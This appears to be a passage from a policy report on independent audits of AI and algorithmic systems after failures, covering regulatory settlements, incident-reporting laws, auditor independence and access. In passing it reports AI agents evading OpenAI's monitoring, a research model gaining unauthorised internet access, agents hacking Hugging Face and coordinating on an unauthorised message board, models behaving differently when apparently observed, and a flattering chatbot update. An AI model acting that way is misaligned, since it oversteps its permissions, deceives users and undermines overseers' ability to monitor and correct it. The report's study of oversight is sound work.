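Rite Aid may not use a system without sound scientific evidence that its results are likely to be accurate. It must also stop using a system if it has reason to believe that errors could seriously harm customers and it can't promptly remove the risk. These rules are demanding and cover employees as well as software. But the assessment is an internal audit, carried out by Rite Aid's own staff and reported to the company's board. The FTC receives a sworn compliance report after the first year and an annual certificate from the chief executive, who may rely on information from the company's senior managers and experts.

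The FTC's order against Rite Aid requires an outside assessor only for data security. An FTC official must approve the assessor and can refuse anyone at their "sole discretion". The assessor may not rely primarily on what management says, and must explain why the evidence is sufficient and state how many hours each member of the team worked. If the FTC asks for the assessor's documents, the assessor cannot withhold them as trade secrets or privileged. Rite Aid must send the first report to the FTC within ten days of its completion and provide later ones on request.

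The FTC's new order against Rite Aid applies its strictest independence rules to reviews of passwords, encryption and staff access to files. It does not require an outsider to examine whether a biometric system wrongly accuses Black customers more often than white ones. This is probably because Rite Aid was already under a 2010 FTC order to maintain a data security program. The 2023 complaint alleged that the company had violated that order too, so the new order fixes the old security program and adds a second, weaker program for biometrics.

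Thirteen years after the first order against Rite Aid, the company's alleged breach of that order led to another complaint and a longer order. Other companies that fail to comply may face the same. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025 after a second bankruptcy, so the rules for biometric systems may never be tested in practice.

### Earnest: yearly tests and events that trigger another

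In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a settlement with Earnest, which had used AI models to decide who could borrow and at what interest rate. The central allegation was that the company had not done enough to limit the risk of harm to non-white and non-citizen applicants (Massachusetts Attorney General, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

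The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which Earnest signed, gives the details. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who did not have at least a green card. It had never tested its models for disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule harms one group more than others. Earnest denies breaking the law.

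Earnest must now test its lending models and automatic rejection rules for fairness every year. If it still uses human underwriters, it must also review their decisions, because the attorney general alleged that underwriters had overridden the models without written rules. An internal oversight team keeps an inventory of every model, including its training data, parameters and test results. The company may no longer use the college default rate or the applicant's school rank.

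Unusually, Earnest must also define "trigger events" that require another test before the next yearly one. The document's examples include an update to a model, a new model, a change in regulators' guidance and a credible complaint from an employee. The last example comes close to requiring an audit after a suspected failure. Complaints from rejected applicants are not among the examples, though Earnest could add them. The audit that follows a trigger event is internal.

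Earnest may hire an outside reviewer to help assess its compliance with the settlement and with credit law, but it doesn't have to. It has 180 days to complete this assessment, then 90 days to correct any problems it finds and another 60 to report to the attorney general, so the first report could arrive as late as 330 days after the settlement took effect. Three more annual reports follow.

The attorney general can check these reports, because her office can demand the raw data and documents on Massachusetts customers and could use them to repeat Earnest's tests. Without that power, the reports would be weak evidence. The state can therefore check more than SafeRent's opponents can, provided it has the staff and uses the power. The public will see less than the state, since the office has agreed not to disclose Earnest's confidential information.

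The settlement also requires Earnest to comply with fair lending law but leaves the company to judge how large a gap between groups is acceptable. It sets no maximum comparable to the four-fifths rule in employment. If the attorney general thinks Earnest has broken the terms, her office must notify the company, give it ten days to reply and meet with it before she can go to the Superior Court in Suffolk County. The settlement forbids Earnest to suggest that the state has approved its practices, which should make it harder to use the settlement for audit-washing.

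### Meta: an auditor whom both sides approve

The largest of these settlements concerns Facebook and Instagram. According to the California Attorney General, 51 attorneys general took part in the agreement with Meta, which owns both services. They alleged that Meta had designed features that drive children and teenagers to compulsive use and had misled the public about the risks. A trial began in federal court in California on 18 August 2026. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that Meta signed a settlement a week later and the judge entered it on 26 August. Meta again settled without conceding anything.

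According to Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, Meta and a State Committee (a bipartisan group of no more than six attorney general offices) must agree on a qualified, independent third-party auditor. The auditor evaluates how Meta carries out the settlement's terms and has access to the personnel, systems and records necessary for that work, including raw and aggregated data, internal documents and communications. It can report concerns directly to the State Committee. If it identifies a material weakness, Meta must develop a corrective action plan, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding.

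This is compliance verification, and the auditor has much wider access than the validator of a SafeRent score needs. Because the auditor reports directly to the committee, Meta cannot hold back a finding until it has negotiated the wording. Meta must act on any flaw that the auditor classifies as a "material weakness" but may reject advice about anything less serious, so disputes between them are likely to concern how to classify a problem as well as whether it exists.

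Swift (2026), in the regulatory news service MLex, puts the Meta settlement at $17 billion and describes the auditor as its key means of enforcement. He reports that Meta whistleblowers and others consider the provision important, though nobody thinks it is perfect. New Mexico won a court order against Meta earlier the same month but didn't get comparable enforcement terms. A settlement can evidently give a state closer supervision of a company than a court victory does, perhaps because a company that wants to end a trial will accept an auditor that a judge might not impose.

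Swift also writes that the auditor and the committee will decide whether Meta is honoring the deal. The terms reported by Tech Policy Press give the auditor less power than that. It can require a plan, but most of its recommendations are not binding. To compel Meta to obey, an attorney general would have to return to the court that entered the judgment. Haley Hinkle, policy counsel at the children's advocacy group Fairplay, welcomed the monitoring as a way to ensure that the protections are "actually effective". Depending on how the auditor designs the work, it may be able to measure effects on children or only check that Meta has installed the promised features.

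### Statutes: reporting an incident is not the same as an audit

A settlement binds only the company that signed it, but legislators have begun to write laws that apply to developers generally. Some require developers to tell the authorities when something has gone wrong, and others require audits at regular intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

| Law | Duty | Timing | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
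| California, SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents | Within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Report serious incidents with high-risk systems | Within 15 days, and sooner for the gravest | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit | Every year | Audits from 2028 |

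The American laws concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models. New York's law will apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Omnilert, SafeRent, Rite Aid and Earnest are not frontier developers, so their cases would not have led to reports under these laws.

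Under California's SB 53, incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports, as in Raji's proposal, but the law does not use their reports to choose which systems to audit. Large developers must disclose how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require them to hire any. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

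The EU's rule covers a wider range of harms because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 days if somebody has died and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

Article 73 is also the only one of these reporting rules that expressly sets out what the company must do internally next. The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An incident therefore triggers something close to a cause review, but the system's own provider conducts it. The authority can use its own powers to investigate further, but Article 73 does not oblige it to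 appoint an independent auditor.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, also postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The delay applies to the checks that a provider must complete before selling a high-risk system. For most uses, the provider can perform these checks itself. Article 73 applies only to incidents with high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect before those dates.

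Illinois went further on independence with SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin a year later. The audits are scheduled yearly, so developers must undergo them even if their systems have not failed. An auditor might well examine the past year's incidents, but someone hurt by a failure in February could wait many months for the next audit.

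None of the reporting duties in California, New York or the EU requires an independent audit after an incident. Earnest's settlement requires testing after certain events but lets the company do it itself, while Illinois requires an annual outside audit. A legislature could combine the two by requiring an outside audit within a fixed time of a serious incident. It would be hard to define "serious" narrowly enough that auditors could keep up, yet broadly enough that a company could not avoid an audit by calling an incident minor.

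### The White House accord

The White House reached an agreement with some of the largest AI companies on 29 September 2026. According to Avani Desai's commentary for Fortune, *Schellman CEO* (2026), the accord asks developers to monitor for risks, set up their own controls and have outside auditors or evaluators test how well these work. Internal teams are to deal with the risks they identify, and an independent board committee is to oversee the findings and the company's response.

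Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to make these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both meet the commitment, one through a thorough review and the other through a narrow check by a firm that had helped to design the controls. Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from rules that favored accredited assessors. But readers can check her argument against legal documents that already contain the kinds of clauses she finds missing. The Rite Aid order specifies who approves the security assessor and what evidence counts, and SafeRent's settlement names an organization to do the work.

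The accord also has a different purpose from a post-failure audit. Desai describes the outside assessments as general tests of a developer's controls. They may uncover a problem, and she would want the assessor to be free to report it without pressure to soften the conclusions. But they need not explain why a particular incident happened or who should be held responsible.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

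OpenAI had no legal duty to commission an independent audit after an incident that same month, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet during the company's internal work. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October, two days after the White House released its accord.

OpenAI (2026) published its own account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, that November. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

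These are substantial changes, and OpenAI lost 11 days of work on its best models during the pause. Many of the organisations in the incident databases did far less. But OpenAI was responsible for the incident and also wrote the account of what it changed, and readers have no auditor's judgment on whether it identified the right cause or whether the new controls would have prevented the incident.

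Two outside researchers, one from the independent evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, had recently tested a related safeguard, OpenAI's monitoring of AI agents. They had deep access for three weeks. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. It also reports that, when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR published the results on 22 October, after the pause, but they describe the monitoring system as of 21 July. They are useful evidence about the company's controls, but they are not a review of the incident, which happened two months after that date.

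The laws in force at the time would have added little. New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect. California's SB 53 applied, but it counts most events as critical safety incidents only if they lead to injury, death or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that only gained limited internet access would not qualify. If OpenAI filed a report, it went to the Office of Emergency Services, and outsiders cannot obtain it through a records request.

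## Independence: who chooses, pays and can dismiss the auditor

OpenAI wrote the account of its own incident in September 2026. An outside firm would have given readers a second opinion, but a firm that OpenAI hired might still have depended on the company for its fee, its instructions and its next contract. Independence therefore depends on who selects the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope, who can end the work and who controls publication, and an auditor can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

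| Auditor | Selects | Pays | Sets the scope | Can end the work | Controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution auditors in Gujarat, India | The factory | The factory | The state's audit rules | The factory, by hiring someone else | The auditor must report to the regulator |
| ORCAA, auditing the hiring-software company HireVue | HireVue | HireVue | HireVue | HireVue, as the client | HireVue |
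| Facebook's privacy assessor since 2020 | Facebook, with a regulator's approval | Facebook | A regulator's order | Facebook, if its independent directors agree | The regulator gets everything, the public a redacted version |

The best evidence that these arrangements change what auditors report comes from factories, not software.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the most polluting kinds of factory in Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires the audit firm. The firm's team visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants and reports to both the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years. No team may audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm may audit the same factory more than three years in a row. Auditors who file false reports can lose their certification.

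*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors routinely lied despite these rules. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at the textile plants that made up most of the sample. Auditors were evidently skipping measurements, and many of their readings fell just below the legal limit. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did.

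The researchers and the regulator then changed the system for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random, for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The change had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
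- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced return visits to check a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These back-checks measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants still under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Auditors at plants under the new system were about 80% less likely to do so. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more truthfully when the factory no longer chose and paid them and somebody might check their readings. The improvement therefore did not come from finding more honest firms.

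Emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system, according to a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They risked the most from an accurate report, because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off utilities at about one in ten of the plants that submitted audits.

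The experiment cannot show which of the four parts had the largest effect. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues cite this two-year trial of environmental auditors in Gujarat as evidence about payment from a common pool, but the trial changed the other three parts at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, a factory could bribe an auditor it had not chosen. With back-checks but no random assignment, an auditor known to be lenient would still get repeat business.

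### What carries over to AI

An AI company that picks and pays its own auditor has the same power over the auditor as a Gujarati factory did, and the auditor has the same reason to be lenient. The remedy is harder to transfer to AI audits, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

A back-check needs something that two teams can measure in the same way. The yearly fairness tests at the student lender Earnest would suit it well, because a second team could rerun the calculation on the same applications and compare the answers, provided the company had kept the version of the model that the auditor tested. A cause review produces no such figure, and two honest teams could read the same emails from Cruise and disagree about whether executives meant to deceive anyone.

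Random assignment also requires many interchangeable auditors. The Gujarat study involved 42 audit firms in its first year, all certified to do the same job at hundreds of broadly similar plants. Few AI systems are that similar, and an expert in hiring software may know little about driverless cars.

Gujarat also had a regulator that wanted the information and could act on it. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator approved the changes and had people on the study team from the start. Truthful reports on AI systems would probably have less effect where no authority receives them or can punish what they reveal.

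### Evidence from other fields

Most of the research that Raji and colleagues collected from other industries supports the Gujarat result. Car owners who can choose their inspector choose a lenient one, and they tend to stop using emissions-testing stations that fail their cars. Familiarity matters as well as money. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient at companies they had inspected before.

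Selling other services to the same client creates another conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also earning consulting fees from it. Many people believe that the firm's fear of losing a lucrative client contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of public companies. An AI auditor that also helps clients build their controls has a similar conflict, since a critical report would reflect badly on its own work. However, one study found that the chance to sell other services did not affect the quality of independent expert reports on takeovers.

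The evidence on replacing auditors regularly is mixed. One accounting study found few benefits, though companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a new audit partner took over. A new auditor also has to learn the system from scratch. Raji and colleagues give the example of housing advertisements on a large platform, where just understanding how the data fit together could take a long time.

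### Facebook's privacy assessments

The FTC's 2012 order required Facebook to get an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), one of the largest accounting firms, assessed the two years to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness".

In late 2015, midway through those two years, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, had obtained user data that an outsider had collected from Facebook in 2014, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018). The privacy group EPIC (2018), which obtained a redacted copy of the assessment through a records request, puts the number of people affected at 87 million. Associated Press' *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* notes that the published version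 leaves unclear whether Facebook ever told PwC about the misuse.

PwC's method made such an omission likely. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, explains that Facebook and Google both chose an attestation, a review that starts from statements by the company's managers. The reasoning can become circular, because managers state that the company has a reasonable privacy programme and the assessor relies on that statement to certify that it does. Facebook's managers also wrote the criteria for judging the programme. Gray quotes a security expert who compares a similar certificate to a high-jump contest in which the company designs its own bar and the certifier confirms that the company cleared it.

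The evidence could also be thin. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that a written policy often counted as proof, and that a company could change the standard from one assessment to the next, as Facebook did. An assessor could confirm that Facebook had rules for outside apps without testing whether any app obeyed them. Gray adds that the FTC's privacy cases usually arise from something the company overlooked or failed to disclose adequately. An assessor who relied on managers' assurances would not learn of a missing control that the managers had overlooked.

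Changing who paid PwC would not have solved this. If the FTC had paid PwC to check the same statements in the same way, PwC could have missed Cambridge Analytica just as easily. The scope and the rules of evidence contributed at least as much to the failure as the source of the fee.

In 2019 the US government sued. It alleged, among other things, that Facebook had failed to maintain a privacy programme reasonably designed to address risks (FTC), which was the very thing PwC had approved. Facebook settled for $5 billion without admitting or denying most of the allegations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) contains the new rules for assessors:

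- Facebook still selects the assessor, but an FTC official must approve the choice.
- Facebook can remove the assessor only if a majority of a committee of independent directors agrees.
- The assessor meets that committee every quarter, for part of the time without managers in the room.
- No finding may rest primarily on what managers assert, and the assessor must justify the evidence, as in the later Rite Aid order.
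- The assessor must sign the report and state in it that the review was independent.

The consulting firm Protiviti did the first assessment under these rules, covering the six months to April 2021. In its 230-page report, the firm approved of the programme's overall structure but found "gaps and weaknesses" that needed "substantial additional work", according to Swift (2021) in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'*. Announcing the report for Facebook in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Protti (2021) called it an objective view and only the first step in a long process.

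Facebook still chose its assessor, yet it received a much more critical report. The stricter rules of evidence probably helped, but Facebook also had a different assessor and a programme only six months old, and any firm would have had good reason to be careful after the scandal.

Facebook and the FTC blacked out the details of the gaps before releasing the report to MLex, so the public learned only that gaps existed. Swift explains that a 2019 Supreme Court decision largely obliges the FTC to accept a company's view of what is confidential.

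The full report, by an assessor whom Facebook could not easily dismiss, gave the FTC evidence that it cited in May 2023 when it moved to tighten the order (FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order*). The agency also alleged that Facebook had let some app developers keep their access to private data until mid-2020, after promising in 2018 to cut them off (FTC). Meta, Facebook's parent company, challenged the proceedings and has argued that the court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). The FTC had still not been able to change the order in April 2026, when the government asked a federal court to let the proceedings continue (MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026).

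A client can also weaken an inquiry without dismissing anyone. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook had other app developers investigated. At a privacy trial in New Mexico in 2026, a former employee testified that executives' anger over the cost and pressure to finish had weakened the investigation, according to Law360's *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told*. The jury found that Meta had lied wilfully 26 times, including about this investigation (Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*), and the judge ordered it to pay $25 billion (Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). The verdict concerns what Meta told the public, so it does not by itself confirm the testimony about costs. But the testimony suggests that protection against dismissal helps less if the client can still limit the budget.

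### Facebook's civil rights audit

Facebook commissioned its civil rights audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, but no regulator ordered it. Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, led the work with Megan Cacace, a partner at the law firm Relman Colfax. They published several reports, including a final 89-page report in July 2020.

Facebook commissioned the audit and chose the auditors, but their conclusions were still harsh. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, they described Facebook's decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump as a significant setback for civil rights, and called its general approach "too reactive and piecemeal". They also criticised its handling of hate speech and of misinformation about voting.

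The audit is less helpful on algorithmic bias. The German Marshall Fund describes it as "not explicitly related to algorithms", and the findings the Fund recounts concern policies and how Facebook enforced them. None of those findings measures whether an algorithm treated one group worse than another. Outsiders produced that kind of evidence by repeatedly testing Facebook's job and housing advertisements.

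Facebook adopted some of the auditors' recommendations, committing to policies against voter suppression and to hiring a senior civil rights official. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to carry out more of them but said that Facebook would not make every change, and nobody could compel it to. Rashad Robinson, president of the civil rights group Color of Change, compared the recommendations to "a road map without a vehicle". Murphy defended the work in 2021, writing that Facebook's later crises had overshadowed many of the audit's "groundbreaking tangible outcomes".

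Facebook also controlled the scope of the civil rights audit, which covered only the United States. Human rights groups accused executives of delaying and narrowing a separate assessment of the company's impact in India.

### The case for commissioned auditors

Commissioned auditors have advantages over outsiders. A company can pay for specialists, order its employees to talk to them and show them confidential code under contract. Cruise's lawyers interviewed 88 people this way. In another commissioned audit, the researchers Wilson and Mislove examined the code of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, and tested it on deliberately biased data. An outsider sending test applications to the same product would have learned much less. The researchers published their full method and results, according to *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field.

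But pymetrics had funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors. The company still marketed the work as a "third-party audit", and other researchers protested in an open letter. Raji and colleagues object that pymetrics also helped decide which questions the auditors would ask. They are more critical of HireVue's audit by the consultancy ORCAA, which reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

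Commissioned audits benefit from money, access and trust, but an auditor can have all three without being chosen by the company. A central fund can pay for specialists. A law or settlement can require employees to cooperate, as Meta's 2026 settlement over teenagers' use of social media does. To protect confidentiality, Raji and colleagues propose a register that would publish summaries of audit results without revealing trade secrets. Without such arrangements, a commissioned audit may be the only way to examine a company from the inside.

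### Accreditation and an oversight board

Raji and colleagues propose that a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditor, or at least that a central fund pay the auditor. They also want an oversight board like the PCAOB, much as Raji proposed in 2021. The board could discipline auditors who break its rules, require companies to change auditors regularly and ban auditors from selling their clients other services.

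Some proposals favour accreditation, usually by a professional body, over licensing by the state. Studies of accountants, dentists and teachers give mixed or disappointing results on whether stricter licensing improves quality, and licensing tends to reduce the number of people who can do the work. The evidence for inspecting auditors is stronger. One study found that inspections by the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board raised the quality of audits by prompting weaker auditors to leave the market. Auditors can also lose accreditation after a failure. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, may withdraw it from an auditor who certifies a food supplier later linked to an outbreak of disease. The same could happen to an AI auditor who cleared a system that later harmed people, although someone would first have to show that a competent audit would have found the fault.

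The Gujarat case shows the risk of relying on accreditation alone. Auditors there had the required degrees and certificates and could be decertified for lying, but they still filed false reports. A certificate shows that an auditor can do the work, but it gives them little reason to do it honestly if the client decides whether to rehire them and nobody checks the results.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* also recommends formal evaluation of AI auditors, and "potentially" accreditation. Its researchers identified 438 people at 189 organisations connected with the field and received 152 survey replies. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit of an AI system.

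### The profession in 2026

AI auditors still have no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026). They may soon have far more responsibility. That month Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify the slowdown. At Anthropic, these evaluators would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and could publish their findings.

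This would give evaluators unusual freedom to publish, but Anthropic could redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. It could not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial rather than technical. Facebook's blacked-out assessment gives their worry some support. An outside body could reduce the problem by ruling on disputed redactions.

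Chiodo and Edwards also object to seating evaluators among the staff. Chiodo says evaluators would get a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks, and would find it hard to criticise people who had become almost their friends. Edwards calls it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". In the study of supplier audits, auditors became more lenient with companies they already knew, which supports this objection. But Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents. One compromise would be to let evaluators interview anyone while keeping their offices, managers and pay outside the company.

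Qualified auditors are scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it lacks. Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028, so demand for these experts will grow even if the profession hasn't agreed on a standard by then.

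## Access: what the auditor can see and what evidence survives

Even an independent, well-qualified auditor may be unable to explain a failure if the company shows them too little or the evidence no longer exists. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and coordinated the attack on a message board that nobody had authorised. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating, as described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Goyal, Cen and Ho's *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), this was the only external investigation. It was limited to seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything not already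 public.

Access of that kind lets an auditor answer some questions about a failure and rules out others.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | How the system behaves now, and whether it treats groups differently | Why it behaves that way |
| White-box | The model's internals, such as its parameters and code | Which part of the model produces a fault | What people knew and decided |
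| Surrounding material | Training data, logs, design documents, staff | What happened on the day, and where a flaw came from | How the model behaves in new situations |

### What each kind of access can answer

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor needs at least black-box access. An auditor cannot determine how a system behaves from training data or design documents alone, because developers can build many different models from the same data. With black-box access, the auditor can observe the system's own outputs and invent test cases, for example by resubmitting a rejected job application with only the applicant's sex changed. The auditor can also reuse the same tests after the company rebuilds the model.

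Black-box access is much less useful for finding causes. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer, the fault may lie in the model or in a filter that should have blocked the answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that an auditor cannot study the two separately from outside. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the answers to those tests without correcting the underlying flaw.

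Cen and Alur are less worried about cheating. They expect a model's answers to an auditor to match its behavior in practice, whereas a human hiring panel can behave better while an auditor is watching. Later evidence weakens that argument. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the models were more cautious when the person asking appeared to work for an AI company, though the effects were small on average.

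White-box access gives auditors better ways to search for faults. They can use the model's calculations to work out which changes to an input push it toward a failure, instead of guessing. They can also train the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability that the developer had suppressed comes back. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot suspected of flattering its users' political views. Many neutral answers are weak evidence that it doesn't, much weaker than finding that nothing in the model's internals distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. But the methods for reading a model's internals are still imperfect, and they don't show what its developers intended.

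Surrounding material can explain those intentions. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula weighted emotional reactions five times as heavily as a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, which a whistleblower made public in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of how Facebook built the system might have made the company justify or abandon that weighting. Access to staff matters as much as access to files, and Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. The explanations of the Cruise crash and the Kenwood alert came largely from logs, messages and interviews.

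According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside auditors of the most advanced models still seldom get more than black-box access, and any deeper access is at the developer's discretion.

### How much access is worth

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from deeper access, compared with more queries or computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and gave them three tasks.

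In the first task, the auditor estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor had enough computing power, while deeper access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. The small gain from deeper access is unsurprising, since unequal treatment is measured from the classifier's outputs.

The second task was to catch a developer who answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. On a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, black-box auditors scored about 0.5 no matter how many queries they made. Access to the model's internals raised the average to roughly 0.7.

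The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Auditors scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer. With both, they scored 0.98. However, auditors with the most data and access averaged only 0.67 on types of lie they had not been trained to detect.

The first two tasks used small artificial classifiers, so the exact figures will not carry over to commercial products, but the pattern is still useful for audits after a failure. An outsider with enough queries can test a hiring tool for bias. However, a company under suspicion has a reason to send the auditor better answers than its customers get, and queries alone may not reveal the difference.

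### Evidence that disappears

The system that caused the harm may no longer exist when an audit begins. In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering ChatGPT update within days of releasing it. The withdrawal protected users, but an outsider who began testing a month later would have examined a different model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, note that a provider may also update or retire a model without telling anyone.

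Even an unchanged model may not repeat its mistake. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a harmful answer once and a harmless one the next time. An auditor who cannot reproduce a failure has not shown that it never happened. To reconstruct the event, they need records of five things:

- **The model version.** Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behavior and the exact version that produced it. The EU's AI Act does not define such a link.
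- **The inputs.** These include the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, and any documents or camera images that the system received.
- **The outputs.** For an AI agent, these include the actions it took through other software and, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends, its written reasoning.
- **The settings.** Alert thresholds, permissions, the degree of randomness and the state of any connected database can all change the result. An agent's memory changes too, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which deals with security incidents, recommends recording those changes in a form that resists tampering.
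- **The human actions.** The record should include who saw an alert, who overrode it and what training they had had. Gaps in such records left questions open in both the Cruise and the Kenwood reviews.

Some of this evidence lasts much longer than the rest. A chip's working memory may be overwritten before the next request. The full text that the model received is usually lost unless someone logged it. Logs last if the company chose to keep them, while document databases keep changing. The model's parameters and training data last longest and often explain the most about a failure, but they usually stay with the developer, so the people first affected have the least access to them.

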